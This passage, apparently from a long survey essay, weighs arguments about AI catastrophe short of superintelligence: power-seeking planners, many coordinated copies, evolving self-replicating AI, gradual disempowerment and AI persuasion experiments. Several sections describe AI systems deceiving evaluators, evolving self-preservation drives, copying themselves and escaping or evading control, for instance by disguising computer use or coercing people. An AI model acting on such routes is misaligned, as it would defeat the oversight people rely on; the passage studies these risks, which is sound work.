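A program that predicts how proteins fold has the skill described in the first item, but it doesn't plan. A chess program plans, but only within the game, and it doesn't know that anyone could switch it off. A system with all three properties could work out why gathering resources and staying switched on would help it. Carlsmith thinks this makes the danger different in kind from ordinary accidents such as nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but doesn't try to spread.

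Carlsmith's definition refers to "some set" of tasks, so a system could meet it while remaining worse than people at most things. But the three properties don't make disaster certain. Carlsmith's argument has six premises, each conditional on the ones before it. In the fourth, misaligned systems seek power in ways that together do more than $1 trillion of damage. In the fifth, this grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity, though people might stop the systems before then. In 2021 Carlsmith put the chance of existential catastrophe by 2070 from this chain of events at about 5%, and in 2022 he raised it to more than 10%. He calls the estimate highly unstable.

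A person could also supply the planning and strategic awareness, and the machine only the advanced capability. Sotos's example is a malevolent human with savant software. Such a person may be easier to catch, since police and intelligence agencies have long experience of watching people. One person can also direct only a limited number of systems at once.

### Acting before victory is certain

Kaj Sotala, a researcher on AI risk, thinks discussions of superintelligence bundle too many abilities together. People worry about a superintelligence because it would have whatever skills it takes to seize control of the world. In *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, Sotala (2018) asks about a system with those skills and no others. He calls them "crucial capabilities" and focuses on social manipulation, cyberwarfare and biological warfare. The longer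 chapter, *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk*, argues that they could emerge anywhere between narrow AI and full superintelligence. How good a system would need to be depends on how well people can defend themselves. For example, a given skill in biological warfare is less dangerous to a world with good vaccines and monitoring.

Sotala also sets a lower threshold for success. An AI has a "major strategic advantage" if its lead is large enough to cause a catastrophe, which he defines as serious harm on a global scale and at least ten million deaths. The AI does not have to survive the attack or rule anything afterwards. Such a disaster could later become existential if it left institutions too weak to control the next dangerous AI project.

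Sotala argues that an AI might attack before it was sure of winning because it might have rivals. A system might have a 10% chance of taking over if it acts today and a 60% chance if it waits a year. If there is a 90% chance that another AI will take over in the meantime, waiting reduces its chance to 6%. It does better by attacking now, even though it will probably fail. Sotala describes a world in which many systems reason like this, and several do catastrophic damage before people contain them. Some might seek only enough independence to protect themselves from stronger AI systems.

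This reasoning applies only to a system that understands its own position and cares about a goal beyond its current task, so Sotala's "dumb" AI is dumb only compared with a superintelligence. Its early, badly prepared attacks would show people what they were facing, though they might kill millions. People would get no such warning in Bostrom's version, where the AI hides until it is ready.

### Enough copies of an ordinary mind

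Bostrom argues that human intelligence would be enough for an actor that was united and had no opponents, which suggests another route to danger. Running many copies of one AI system can provide that unity. Karnofsky argues in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* that AI no more capable than people could defeat humanity by outnumbering it and controlling more resources.

He estimates the number of copies by comparing the computation needed to train a system with the computation needed to run it. He assumes that training the first human-level AI takes 10³⁰ arithmetic operations and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ operations a second. The computing power used for training could run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds, which is about 300 million years, or roughly 300 million copies for one year each. This would be over 100 times the personnel of the US armed forces and between 5% and 10% of the world's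 working-age population. The copies could then earn money to rent more computers, and research how to run more copies on each computer.

Karnofsky took these figures from a report that estimates the computing needs of future AI by comparison with the brain. He chose values that fit human-level AI arriving around 2036, and says a later date would mean more copies. The number depends heavily on how much computing power it takes to train the model compared with running a copy. If each copy took 100 times as much computing power to run as he assumed, there would be about three million copies. Amodei gives a newer figure of that size. He expects that by about 2027 the resources used to train a powerful model could run millions of copies of it, each working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. Two million such copies could do as much thinking in a day as 20 to 200 million people, though slow experiments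 and software would hold them back.

Karnofsky expects the objection that people could unplug the computers. He replies that the systems could recruit or coerce people to rent property and servers for them, or make a company's computers appear to be doing their normal work. Once they had a safe base, they could build weapons or infiltrate the machines that people relied on to fight back. Limiting the number of copies might not help for long, because one escaped system could make many more if computing power is plentiful.

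Karnofsky's argument shows that a large, hostile and coordinated population of human-level systems would be very dangerous, but not that such a population is likely. He says he is assuming, "for some weird reason", that people keep building systems that coordinate to overthrow them. When critics suggest that AI systems belonging to different companies and governments would hold one another in check, he answers that this doesn't help if the systems are willing to coordinate against people. That is true, but it is disputed whether they would be willing. Copies of one model might share an aim, but systems trained by rival companies might not, and Sotala's scenario depends on such systems distrusting each other.

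The two writers therefore expect different warnings. Systems that compete have a reason to attack early, when people could still defeat many of them, while systems that cooperate have a reason to wait. Karnofsky compares the second case to a revolution, where people start fighting very quickly once they see a chance to win together.

### One threshold or several

Carlsmith and Karnofsky still set a threshold for danger, but they put it below superintelligence. Carlsmith puts it at a combination of skill, planning and awareness. Karnofsky argues that many copies of an AI can make up for a lack of individual brilliance, so the threshold depends on how many copies there are as well as how capable each one is. Someone who thinks danger begins only at superintelligence could reply that 300 million cooperating copies are a superintelligence. The disagreement would then be partly about what the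 word means, but it would still matter to safety testers, because each copy could look unremarkable by itself.

Sotala's argument replaces the single threshold with many, including one for cyberattacks and another for biological weapons. Each moves as defences improve or decay. Turchin and Denkenberger similarly argue in *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence* that different types of catastrophe dominate at each level of AI's power. Sotos's formula has no threshold, because each additional capable person adds a little risk. Software raises the total risk by making more people capable.

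These arguments are much stronger for catastrophe than for existential catastrophe. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) accept that limited systems can be hard to control if people deploy them widely enough or connect them to important decisions, but they insist that evidence of severe harm is not evidence of extinction. People live in many places and in different circumstances, and some could adapt even after an unprecedented disaster. Anyone who predicts extinction has to explain why everyone would fail to adapt. Narrow skill in biology could explain this only if a microbe of the kind Sotos fears is possible. Carlsmith and Karnofsky instead explain it by capable opponents that keep working against the survivors. This makes their conclusion more plausible but brings them closer to Bostrom, because such opponents need much more than one narrow skill.

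Sotos says that excellent savant software for biology must exist before any superintelligence, since a superintelligence must by definition excel at biology. This doesn't follow, because a superintelligence could acquire its biological skill at the same time as its other skills, and people might never have a separate biology program to misuse.

The length of time between the lower thresholds and superintelligence therefore matters. MIRI's *The Problem* argues that AI is unlikely to stay for long at the level of the best human scientists. It predicts that weak systems will mix subhuman and superhuman skills, and that strong ones will fall well outside the human range. If the gap lasts only a few months, governments have almost the same deadline to prepare for misuse as for superintelligence. A commenter on *The Problem* objects that superhuman AI will arrive in a very different world from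 today's if systems about as good as people at software engineering and computer security exist for several years first. In that case, both defenders and groups like Aum Shinrikyo would have had years to use the weaker systems.

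## The case that adaptation is enough

Most of the dangers described so far involve a planner, either a person with good software or an AI with aims of its own. Bacteria become resistant to antibiotics without planning or understanding anything. An antibiotic kills most of the bacteria in a patient, but the few that happen to resist it multiply, and after enough rounds the drug stops working. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry think AI systems could escape human control in much the same way. If the systems can copy themselves with differences that later copies inherit, selection will spread whatever helps them persist, and this could happen well before any of them is superintelligent.

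### What natural selection requires

Natural selection requires that something copies itself (replication), that the copies resemble their parents (heredity) but not exactly (variation), and that some of the differences affect how many copies each one leaves (differential success). The 2022 article *Some Thoughts on AI Stimulated by Michael Wooldridge’s Book* concludes that computers can't succeed humanity unless they learn to replicate without human help and keep getting better at it. That is too strong, since a single superintelligence of the kind Bostrom describes wouldn't need descendants, but it does apply to dangers that come from evolution.

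Today's AI systems meet the four conditions more easily separately than together. Replication is easy because a trained model is a file, and in tests some systems have copied themselves without anyone's help. But exact copies have no variation, so a model that only copies its own file cannot evolve, as Hintze (2026) points out in *Self-Replicating Language Models*. Variation and selection are also common without self-replication. For example, engineers improve bus timetables by generating variants and keeping the best.

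AI agents come closer, because an agent's instructions, memory and tools can change without anyone retraining its underlying model. Rana and Singh cite Continual Harness, a system in which an agent rewrites its own prompt, skills and memory during one continuous run. If such an agent also started copies of itself and passed its notes to them, it would have replication, heredity and variation. Selection would follow as soon as some versions lasted longer than others.

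At least one research system already meets all four conditions under supervision. The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Boudry discusses, picks a coding agent from an archive, uses a language model to write a new version of it, and tests that version on programming problems. Agents that do well produce more offspring.

### Breeders and ecosystems

Müller and colleagues distinguish two settings in which AI could evolve. In a "breeder" scenario, people set the criteria for success and control reproduction, as farmers do with cattle. In an "ecosystem" scenario, programs copy themselves in an open environment without anyone setting such criteria or controlling reproduction, and the programs that are good at surviving remain.

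Since the 1960s, programmers have used "genetic algorithms" to breed solutions when there are too many candidates to check one by one. The best evidence about ecosystems comes from artificial worlds such as Tierra, where small programs compete for memory and processing time without further instructions. Over many generations, parasites appeared, then parasites of the parasites, along with deception and arms races. Müller and colleagues conclude that selfish replication reliably produces such behaviour even in very simple systems. However, Tierra's programs never left their sandbox and faced no human defenders.

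The authors think methods like the Darwin Gödel Machine are moving AI towards the ecosystem scenario. Boudry disagrees. He considers this breeding, because people chose the two sets of coding problems that determine which agents reproduce, and no agent has reproduced outside the experiment. He is right that it is breeding now, but that would change if the agents could find their own computers to run on, whatever tests their designers had used before.

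### Why control might fail

Attempts to control reproduction can themselves select for traits that evade control. Suppose a million copies of a program are running, and 100 of them have an inherited trait that helps them avoid deletion. A purge deletes 99.9% of the ordinary copies but only half of the evasive ones, which leaves about 1,000 ordinary copies and 50 evasive ones. The evasive share has risen from 0.01% to about 5%. If the survivors grow back to a million and a second purge deletes the same share of each kind, about 96% of the remaining copies will be evasive. Müller and colleagues argue that any imperfect control will have this effect, and compare it to the overuse of antibiotics.

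Imperfect control can still be useful. Antibiotics have saved many lives despite resistance. Doctors also slow resistance by giving several drugs at once, because a bacterium that survives one will probably not survive the others. Defenders could likewise combine independent methods of finding and deleting rogue software. The arithmetic also assumes that evasive variants already exist and that their copies inherit the evasive trait, which depends on how the software copies itself.

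Rabies shows how much selection can achieve without intelligence. The virus makes many infected animals aggressive and collects in their saliva, so their bites spread it. But it acquired this ability through a long history of selection inside mammals, which a newly released AI would not have.

Müller and colleagues ran into this problem when they compared AI to the covid-19 pandemic, asking whether it was approaching "a kind of Wuhan moment". Boudry objected that the covid-19 virus came from a lineage that had been evolving in wild animals for hundreds of millions of years. Müller and colleagues agreed in their reply, but said they had meant that people knew the possible routes to a new disease before the pandemic and could have regulated them more strictly.

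AI might not need so long. A bacterium has to wait for a useful mutation, and skills that an animal learns don't pass into its genes. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research notes that an AI could pass on what it had learned and improve itself by design. Bacteria can sometimes skip this wait by taking up resistance genes that unrelated bacteria have already evolved. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* describes a possible equivalent, in which a language model predicts what functions it needs to survive, then finds and adds the code for them. A system would have to be fairly capable to do this, so the faster route relies partly on intelligence. The rabies virus has no intelligence, which makes it a poor guide to this kind of adaptation.

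### The domestication reply

In *The Selfish Machine*, an essay for general readers, Boudry quotes the computer scientist Yann LeCun, who argues that we should expect no survival instinct in AI because AI systems "did not pass through the crucible of natural selection". Boudry then turns to Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, who disagrees. In a 2023 paper, *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks argued that competition between AI companies already amounts to Darwinian selection. He expects it to give AI systems drives for self-preservation, dominance and the gathering of resources. Unlike Bostrom's argument about resources, this one doesn't require a system to work out that resources would be useful, since systems that happened to gather them would outlast the others.

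Boudry and Friederich (2025) reply in *The Selfish Machine?* that selection doesn't always produce selfishness. The more that intelligent agents with foresight direct an evolutionary process, the less it resembles evolution in the wild. They call the guided kind domestication. Human Progress' *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?* explains that the test for domestication is who controls reproduction. House cats are only partly domesticated by this test, because most roam freely and choose their own mates. Dogs are mostly gentle with people because owners put down, or refuse to breed, dogs that attack people. AI companies and their customers similarly prefer helpful, obedient models, so selection in a ruthless market could still favour docility.

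Müller and colleagues reply, among other things, that farmers bred cattle and maize for traits such as the taste of milk or the size of a stalk, which don't affect whether people can control them. Developers breed AI for cognitive ability, which could help it escape. Boudry points out that chess programs have grown far stronger than any grandmaster without becoming harder to control. But skill at chess wouldn't help a program escape, whereas skill at finding software flaws would help an agent leave the computer it was running on. Boudry's example does show that ability alone doesn't give a system a desire to escape.

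Another objection is that nobody controls the breeding. Anyone can download an open-weight model, alter it and pass it on, and hobbyists, competitors and criminals want different things from it. Boudry replies that thousands of farmers and dog owners also bred animals without a central plan, and their varied tastes produced many kinds of dog instead of one dangerous kind. But by his own test, the number of breeders matters less than whether anyone decides on each copy. A hobbyist who runs an altered model makes that decision, but nobody does when an agent rents a server and starts a copy of itself there.

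The two sides continued the argument in July 2026 in PNAS, the journal that had published the paper on evolvable AI. In a commentary, Boudry called the paper's assessment of how close the danger was "overstated". Müller and colleagues replied that even breeding can go wrong, because people testing a complex system can judge only its behaviour and may miss rare catastrophic failures. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry accepts that this carries some risk, but notes that breeders worked for millennia without any knowledge of genetics.

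Those breeders faced smaller consequences when they missed a flaw, because a bad-tempered dog endangers only the people who meet it. But suppose an AI model fails dangerously once in a million uses. A tester who tries it 10,000 times has about a 99% chance of never seeing the failure. If people then use the released model a billion times, it will fail about 1,000 times.

They also disagree about deception. Müller and colleagues say that deception, whether evolved or trained, gives an AI leverage over people, which it could use to gain the ability to replicate. Boudry thinks current models only appear to deceive, just as a chatbot can appear to be in love. A moth whose wings mimic something else doesn't understand the trick either, but its genes spread when the trick works. He sees no such feedback for a language model, since its future doesn't depend on whether it fools anyone.

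### A theory of AI that designs its successors

This kind of feedback would arise if people used their impressions of AI systems to decide which ones got to reproduce more. Harris (2026) models this in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*. In the model, AI systems design their successors, and people decide how much computing power to give each system's descendants. That amount is the system's fitness. People never lose control of reproduction, so the model describes a breeder scenario.

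Harris starts from a result that the biologist Ronald Fisher published in 1930. If offspring are identical to their parents, the average fitness *f* of a population changes in each generation by

change in mean fitness = variance of *f* / mean of *f*

Suppose half of a population leaves one offspring each and the other half leaves three. Mean fitness is 2 and the variance is 1. If offspring inherit their parents' fitness, the mean rises by the variance divided by the mean, which is 0.5, to 2.5. A variance can't be negative, so under this rule mean fitness never falls. But the rule no longer holds if offspring can differ greatly from their parents, and an AI might design a successor that has almost nothing in common with it.

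Harris therefore models AI evolution as a branching tree of programs that never returns to an earlier design. Fitness doesn't have to rise in this model, and it could fall to zero if each program designs a slightly worse successor. A program's long-run success depends on how well its descendants do, which Harris measures with a "lineage exponent". This is the geometric mean, over a very long run of generations, of the descendants' average fitness in each generation. A lineage that alternates between an average fitness of 4 and one of 1 has an exponent of 2, the same as a lineage that stays at 2. A program with few immediate offspring can still win in the long run if those offspring are good at designing programs.

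Fitness does climb to the highest level the programs can reach if two further conditions hold. Fitness must have an upper limit, and every program must have some minimum chance of producing a "locked" successor, roughly one that starts a line of descendants just like itself. Locking lets a successful design persist instead of disappearing when its successors turn out worse.

The result on deception bears most directly on Boudry's argument. If an AI's fitness is the sum of its real ability and its success in fooling the people who evaluate it, evolution will favour both. A system that scores 8 for ability and 3 for deception will beat an honest one that scores 10 for ability, even though people would be better off with the honest one. Boudry says deception will evolve only if deceptiveness is heritable and improves an AI's chances over many generations. In Harris's model, deceptiveness can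 meet both conditions without any AI going feral first.

The result depends on deception increasing a system's fitness. Boudry observes that AI companies retrain models they catch deceiving people, so only deception that goes unnoticed could raise fitness. Harris suggests basing reproduction on performance in a well-defined computing task rather than on human judgement, which would remove the reward for fooling people. Systems might still pass the task without doing what its designers wanted, like the circuit Krakovna described that picked up a signal from nearby computers. The model also leaves out communication between AI systems, and its programs can't change their strategy in response to what people do.

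### Language models that evolve

Hintze tested whether language models can meet the conditions for natural selection in practice. The simplest of his artificial organisms is a tiny language model that produces a piece of text when it receives the phrase "Let there be life!" The text is both a computer program and the material for training the next model. An environment that Hintze calls "the box" runs the program, which builds a new model and trains it to reproduce the text. The box then prompts the new model. Because a language model chooses its output partly at random, it sometimes makes copying errors, which serve as mutations.

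An existing AI model, Claude Opus 5.5, wrote the original text, which was 1,791 characters long. Hintze followed one line of descent for three generations and took 20 offspring from each. About 14 in each generation were exact copies, and the rest had errors that stopped the program from working. When he added text that the program ignores, one mutation in that text was harmless, and all 20 of the mutant's offspring inherited it. He also asked nine leading AI models to write such a text from a description of the box, and five produced one that replicated.

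To find out whether selection could improve such a system, Hintze made a poor copier and gave it 48 adjustable "genes", which mutations could alter without breaking the program. He ran populations of 100 and gave each organism the same amount of computation, so those that needed less computation to train and copied accurately left more working offspring. Over 16 generations, the share of exact copies rose from 5.5% to 92%. Two mutations accounted for the improvement, one enlarging the model and the other speeding up its learning. In an earlier run that rewarded only speed, a mutant that hardly trained its offspring took over, and the population died out in the next generation.

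Another lineage carried a 64-letter table that controlled play in a simple game of catching small falling blocks and avoiding large ones. At each step, the box kept the offspring that played best. The table was perfect after 107 steps, which took an hour and a quarter on one graphics processor. Traits deteriorated when they were not under selection. In one lineage that carried a list of 100 facts, 26 of the facts had mutated after 300 steps.

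These organisms lived under very artificial conditions. The box ran their programs, gave them computing power and kept them off the internet. Hintze also designed the places where useful mutations could occur and chose what counted as success in the game. The experiment therefore shows that language models can vary, inherit and undergo selection, but not that they would survive outside those conditions.

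More realistic forms of copying worked much less well. Hintze let a model copy its weights, the numbers it learns in training, with small random changes. He started 100 populations at each of four mutation rates. Their average score in the block game rose from 50% to no more than 60%, and most populations with the highest mutation rate died out. Twelve of those populations stopped evolving because a mutation had switched off the line of code that made mutations. Models with that mutation produced only exact copies of themselves, so none of their offspring inherited a fatal error, and the copies took over. Selection here favoured an end to variation rather than escape from control, which Müller and colleagues expect it to favour. Without variation, a population can't adapt to new controls.

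Hintze also had a small commercial model with 600 million parameters train a child on text the parent had written. After two days on a powerful processor, the child had recovered only about a third of its parent's advantage over guessing on a set of tests. He estimates that producing a population of 100 better-trained children would take four and a half years on one consumer graphics card. He concludes that large models are not yet on this path, but he is more worried about tiny ones, because someone could breed a small replicator to exploit a security flaw rather than catch blocks.

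He didn't test the method that most resembles what Müller and colleagues fear, in which a model copies itself exactly and then fine-tunes the copy on material that it inherits and changes. This would keep the parent's abilities and pass on what it had learned, without full training.

### A threshold of complexity

Müller and colleagues would replace AGI as the threshold with the complexity a system needs before it can evolve towards still greater complexity. Hintze's organisms could evolve without passing that threshold. In a lineage he selected for copying accurately and with few resources, selection made the model simpler. The resources needed per copy fell more than 20,000-fold, partly because the model lost its attention layer, the component that lets a language model relate words to one another. Harris's tree allows for ever more complex programs, but he assumes this rather than deriving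 it.

So nobody has shown where this threshold is, or that there is only one. The checks that Rana and Singh propose would help regulators decide whether a system can evolve, but not whether it would get cleverer. It might not need to get cleverer to be dangerous. *Robot Evolution*, a 2021 article, argues that evolving robots could do significant harm even if they were only as intelligent as animals, because they would have bodies and could cooperate as ants and wasps do.

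### If AI systems went feral

Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that superintelligent AI systems could gravely endanger human societies if they reproduced without supervision and competed as wild organisms do. That claim is about systems that are already superintelligent, so agreeing with it doesn't concede that adaptation alone is enough.

Boudry has since gone further, finding it plausible in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that some kind of AI is bound to go feral eventually, either by accident or because someone releases it on purpose. He accepts the comparison with antibiotics and expects such systems to be very hard to eliminate. Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) adds that people have eradicated only one infectious disease, smallpox, after centuries of effort.

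But he doesn't think it would be the end of the world. He predicts a long arms race, with obedient AI systems hunting the feral ones. In his view, adaptation can make AI a lasting nuisance or worse. But parasites rarely drive their hosts extinct, and he thinks feral AI would be an existential risk only if it improved too fast for anyone to respond, in something like Bostrom's explosion.

Parasites may be the wrong comparison, because a parasite needs its host. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research instead describes a competitor, which shares resources with people and will sooner or later divert some that they need to live. Feral AI would at first depend on people for electricity and new computers, so it would have little to gain from their deaths, but it wouldn't need people if machines could supply these. Competitors sometimes wipe each other out, and Boudry mentions that early humans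 exterminated several species of large animal. He answers that those animals were no match for humans in intelligence, whereas feral AI would face domesticated AI. His answer is reassuring only if the domesticated systems are at least as capable as the feral ones and remain on our side.

The practical disagreement is smaller than the theoretical one. Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents, although he dislikes the precautionary principle that Müller and colleagues invoke. He thinks the principle ignores the benefits people give up, and he blames it for deaths from air pollution in countries that rejected nuclear power. Müller and colleagues want central human control of AI reproduction that is "absolute and complete". By their argument, anything less will select for AIs that escape control, but people all over the world already have copies of open-weight models.

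Rana and Singh propose rules that developers of high-impact agents could follow now. Developers would keep records of each agent's ancestry, including its prompts, memory and tools. They wouldn't release agents that could acquire cloud computing on their own, and they would need a way to revoke every variant. These rules might prevent an accident at a company that obeyed them, but they wouldn't stop someone who ignored them from releasing an agent deliberately.

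## The case that social reach is enough

Feral software would have to find computers that nobody had given it, but people install most AI systems on purpose and give them work. A fourth group of writers thinks people could lose control of their future this way, by giving AI more and more of the jobs that run society, even if no system ever escaped, rebelled or became much cleverer than a person.

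Paul Christiano set out an early version in *What failure looks like* (2019). He starts from the fact that machine learning works best on goals that people can measure. Software can try thousands of messages to find which ones get someone to vote for a candidate. It can't use the same trial and error to help that person decide whether to vote for her, because no quick measurement shows whether the help worked. Christiano expects measurable goals to increasingly displace those that are hard to measure. A police force that uses AI to make people feel safer might end up hiding its failures and suppressing complaints. For a while people would notice such problems and choose better measures, but eventually the system would become too complicated for them to correct. Many would be getting richer in the meantime, and Christiano thinks there may never be a moment when most people agree that things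 have gone wrong.

He also describes a more violent ending, in which some AI systems seek influence for themselves and behave well until society can no longer recover from many of them failing at once. That ending requires systems with something like Carlsmith's strategic awareness, but the slow one doesn't.

### Small disruptions that add up

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes two routes to an existential catastrophe. The decisive route is an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a superintelligence seizing control. The accumulative route is a series of smaller disruptions that gradually weaken society's ability to recover, until one more shock causes an irreversible collapse.

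Her example takes place in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Fake videos and messages have made it hard to know what to believe, and people censor themselves because they assume someone is watching. Criminals use networks of hacked household devices to attack power grids. Civilisation has survived all of this. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts the power on three continents. Financial markets, already unstable because of automated trading, collapse. People riot, and disinformation makes it harder to restore order. Governments are too busy with crises at home to help one another, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

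Damage from disruptions accumulates when it happens faster than people repair it. Suppose a society can absorb a shock of up to 100 units, and that AI-related disruptions lower this limit by five units a year while repairs raise it by three. After 30 years the limit is 40, so a shock of 50 units, which the society could once have survived, causes a collapse. If repairs raised the limit by five units a year, it would stay at 100. Kasirzadeh allows for partial recoveries but expects an overall decline.

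She considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out or losing its potential for good. She replies that today's world is far more interconnected, and points to how quickly covid-19 disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic shows how fast a shock can spread, but the world also recovered, and the same connections helped vaccines to spread. She also offers a weaker version of her hypothesis, about catastrophe rather than existential catastrophe, and her scenario supports that version better.

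The scenario also relies on dangerous capabilities, not just social reach. It ends with an extremely skilled cyberattack, and private laboratories have meanwhile been using AI to develop deadlier pathogens. It shows how AI's place in society could make such capabilities more dangerous, but not that social reach would be enough to make AI dangerous without them.

### When institutions stop needing people

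*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a process that requires neither an attack nor a collapse. Institutions serve people as well as they do partly because people deliberately steer them, for example by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and partly because institutions need people in order to function. Kulveit and colleagues think this second reason matters more than we realise, because nobody has ever seen what happens when institutions don't need people.

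Companies supply coffee because customers can pay for it, and customers can pay mainly because someone needs their work. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of American GDP, and payments for labour have stayed at around 60% for over a century. States need people too, as taxpayers, workers and soldiers, and they need most citizens to obey the law without constant force. Even Stalin's security apparatus needed people to staff it, and people can refuse orders. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this dependence pushed governments to educate their citizens and give them rights. The dependence is weaker in states that live on oil revenue. They collect little or no tax from their citizens, who then take less part in politics, and they can use the oil money to keep the elite and the army loyal.

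AI could remove these needs one at a time. A company that keeps human workers and managers might lose business to one that replaces them with cheaper, faster machines. As wages shrink, people have less to spend, so companies have less reason to make what those people want. A government that raises most of its revenue from AI companies has less reason to care whether its citizens are healthy, educated or content. If it also automates its police and army, it no longer needs people who might refuse to fire on a crowd.

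Culture could change in a similar way. Harmful ideologies have always needed people to spread them, and those that ruined their followers tended to die out. AI systems can now pass ideas to one another. When the early Bing chatbot behaved erratically in 2023, it sometimes called itself Sydney. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts became training data for later models, and a short prompt could then bring out similar behaviour in another company's model. Sydney did little harm, but Kulveit and colleagues see it as an early example of a cultural pattern that persists because machines reproduce it easily.

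Kulveit and colleagues warn that taxing AI companies and sharing the money with citizens would not solve the problem. Citizens would come to depend for their income on a government that no longer needed their taxes. Companies that had grown rich from AI would also have more money to spend on lobbying against the tax.

Disempowerment could be relative or absolute. In relative disempowerment, people stay well off, perhaps richer than today, but have less and less say in what happens. In absolute disempowerment, they can no longer meet their basic needs, because AI-run businesses outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. Wages might be a poor early sign of either. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise while AI takes over the first tasks, then collapse before automation is complete.

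Chin describes the economic part of this as a chain in which AI spreads, displaces workers and leaves them unable to afford necessities. Because no single system or event causes the harm, much of the protection has to come from managing how society adopts AI and making sure people's needs are met.

None of this requires a superintelligence, a takeover or even misaligned AI, since each system could be doing exactly what its owner asked. But it does require very capable AI. Kulveit and colleagues assume machines that can compete with people in almost every role, including decision-making, art and companionship. No single system has to fill all these roles, and the machines only have to be better value than people. But institutions will still need people as long as only people can do much of the essential work. Kulveit and colleagues quote the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who estimated in 2024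 that, once someone has built AGI, there is a 50% chance of humanity gradually ceding control to it and dying out as a result. Social reach could therefore be enough without superintelligence, but probably not without something close to AGI.

### How much influence AI has already

AI systems can influence people without replacing them. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) note in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* that hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots each week, sometimes about politics. Political campaigns also reportedly use AI to text with voters. To measure how persuasive such conversations can be, the researchers ran four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, with 6,923 participants and almost 19,000 conversations.

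In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a position on British policy from 0 to 100. They then chatted by text with an AI system or a person who tried to persuade them, without being told which, and rated the position again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about something other than politics.

The human persuaders ranged from ordinary people to 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the positions to argue for, and the researchers paid them to prepare for about eight hours. The best performers among the debaters, canvassers and tournament winners could win up to £1,000. Later, 43 of the debaters came back after spending about eight hours with a coaching tool that showed them what the AI would have written in their place.

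| Human persuaders | Change in agreement compared with the control group | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Top performers in an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

Among participants who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a person, depending on the group.

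The AI systems seem to have won mostly by saying more. They wrote an average of 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to roughly human length and speed, its factual claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and it did no better than the coached debaters. Across the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants were largely unable to tell which claims were false. This supports the view that reach can matter without a superior mind. At human speed, the AI was about as persuasive as some of the world's best debaters, but it can also write much faster and to a great many people at once.

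The fourth experiment tested whether AI could also change what people did. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. Compared with the control group, the AI increased the average donation by 21 pence, and the canvassers increased it by about seven pence.

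Most of the influence faded. In September 2026 the researchers contacted the participants again. Among those from the first three experiments who replied, typically ten months after their conversation, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The effect on donations had also disappeared. Nobody has yet tested whether repeated conversations would sustain the change or add to it.

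These effects are a long way from control over a society. The researchers paid people to take part, and outside an experiment few people would spend 14 minutes discussing policy with a stranger. Rival campaigns would also have their own AI systems. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that how many people a message reaches can matter more than how persuasive it is. People had also chosen the positions and the charity that the AI argued for. A politician or company that used such a system, or the company that supplied it, might gain power over other people, but people in general wouldn't have lost power to machines.

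The number of chatbot users is an even weaker measure of dependence, since someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe could easily find it elsewhere. Kulveit and colleagues suggest more useful measures, such as how many major business decisions are made mostly by AI systems and how much money those systems spend without supervision. Another is labour's share of the economy, which should eventually fall towards zero if their argument is right.

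### Whether people would resist

Petr Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues for describing a public that mostly lets this happen. He says they include the feedback that makes matters worse but leave out the feedback that would slow the process. He expects conflict because new technology has often provoked it. The Luddites, English textile workers, smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the early 1830s. Many workers whom AI threatens today are highly skilled and may be better at organising. Jedlička also doubts that every country would follow the same path, since EU labour protections and the Chinese Communist Party's control over the economy could change how AI spreads.

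Jedlička adds that predictions about AI can affect what happens. If enough people believe that machines are about to take over, they may force governments to restrict AI first. He calls such a change of course a "social singularity" and notes that it would make the original prediction self-defeating.

Christiano does discuss resistance, as do Kulveit and colleagues, but they all expect it to fail. Christiano foresees badly directed populist movements and expects any country that really slows down to fall behind economically and militarily. Kulveit and colleagues fear that an automated security force could predict protests and break them up before they had any effect. Jedlička himself acknowledges that the Luddites had little lasting success, that a failed revolt could strengthen the existing order, and that people might still lose control for good.

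His examples show that people would probably resist, but their success may depend on when they do. Hollywood writers who went on strike in 2023, partly over the use of AI, could pressure studios because the studios needed their work. If AI could write equally good scripts, a strike would cost the studios little. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people lose their bargaining power at the same rate as they become unnecessary. If so, people would have to resist early, when AI was still making many of them richer and the need to resist was hardest to see.

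### The point where dependence becomes permanent

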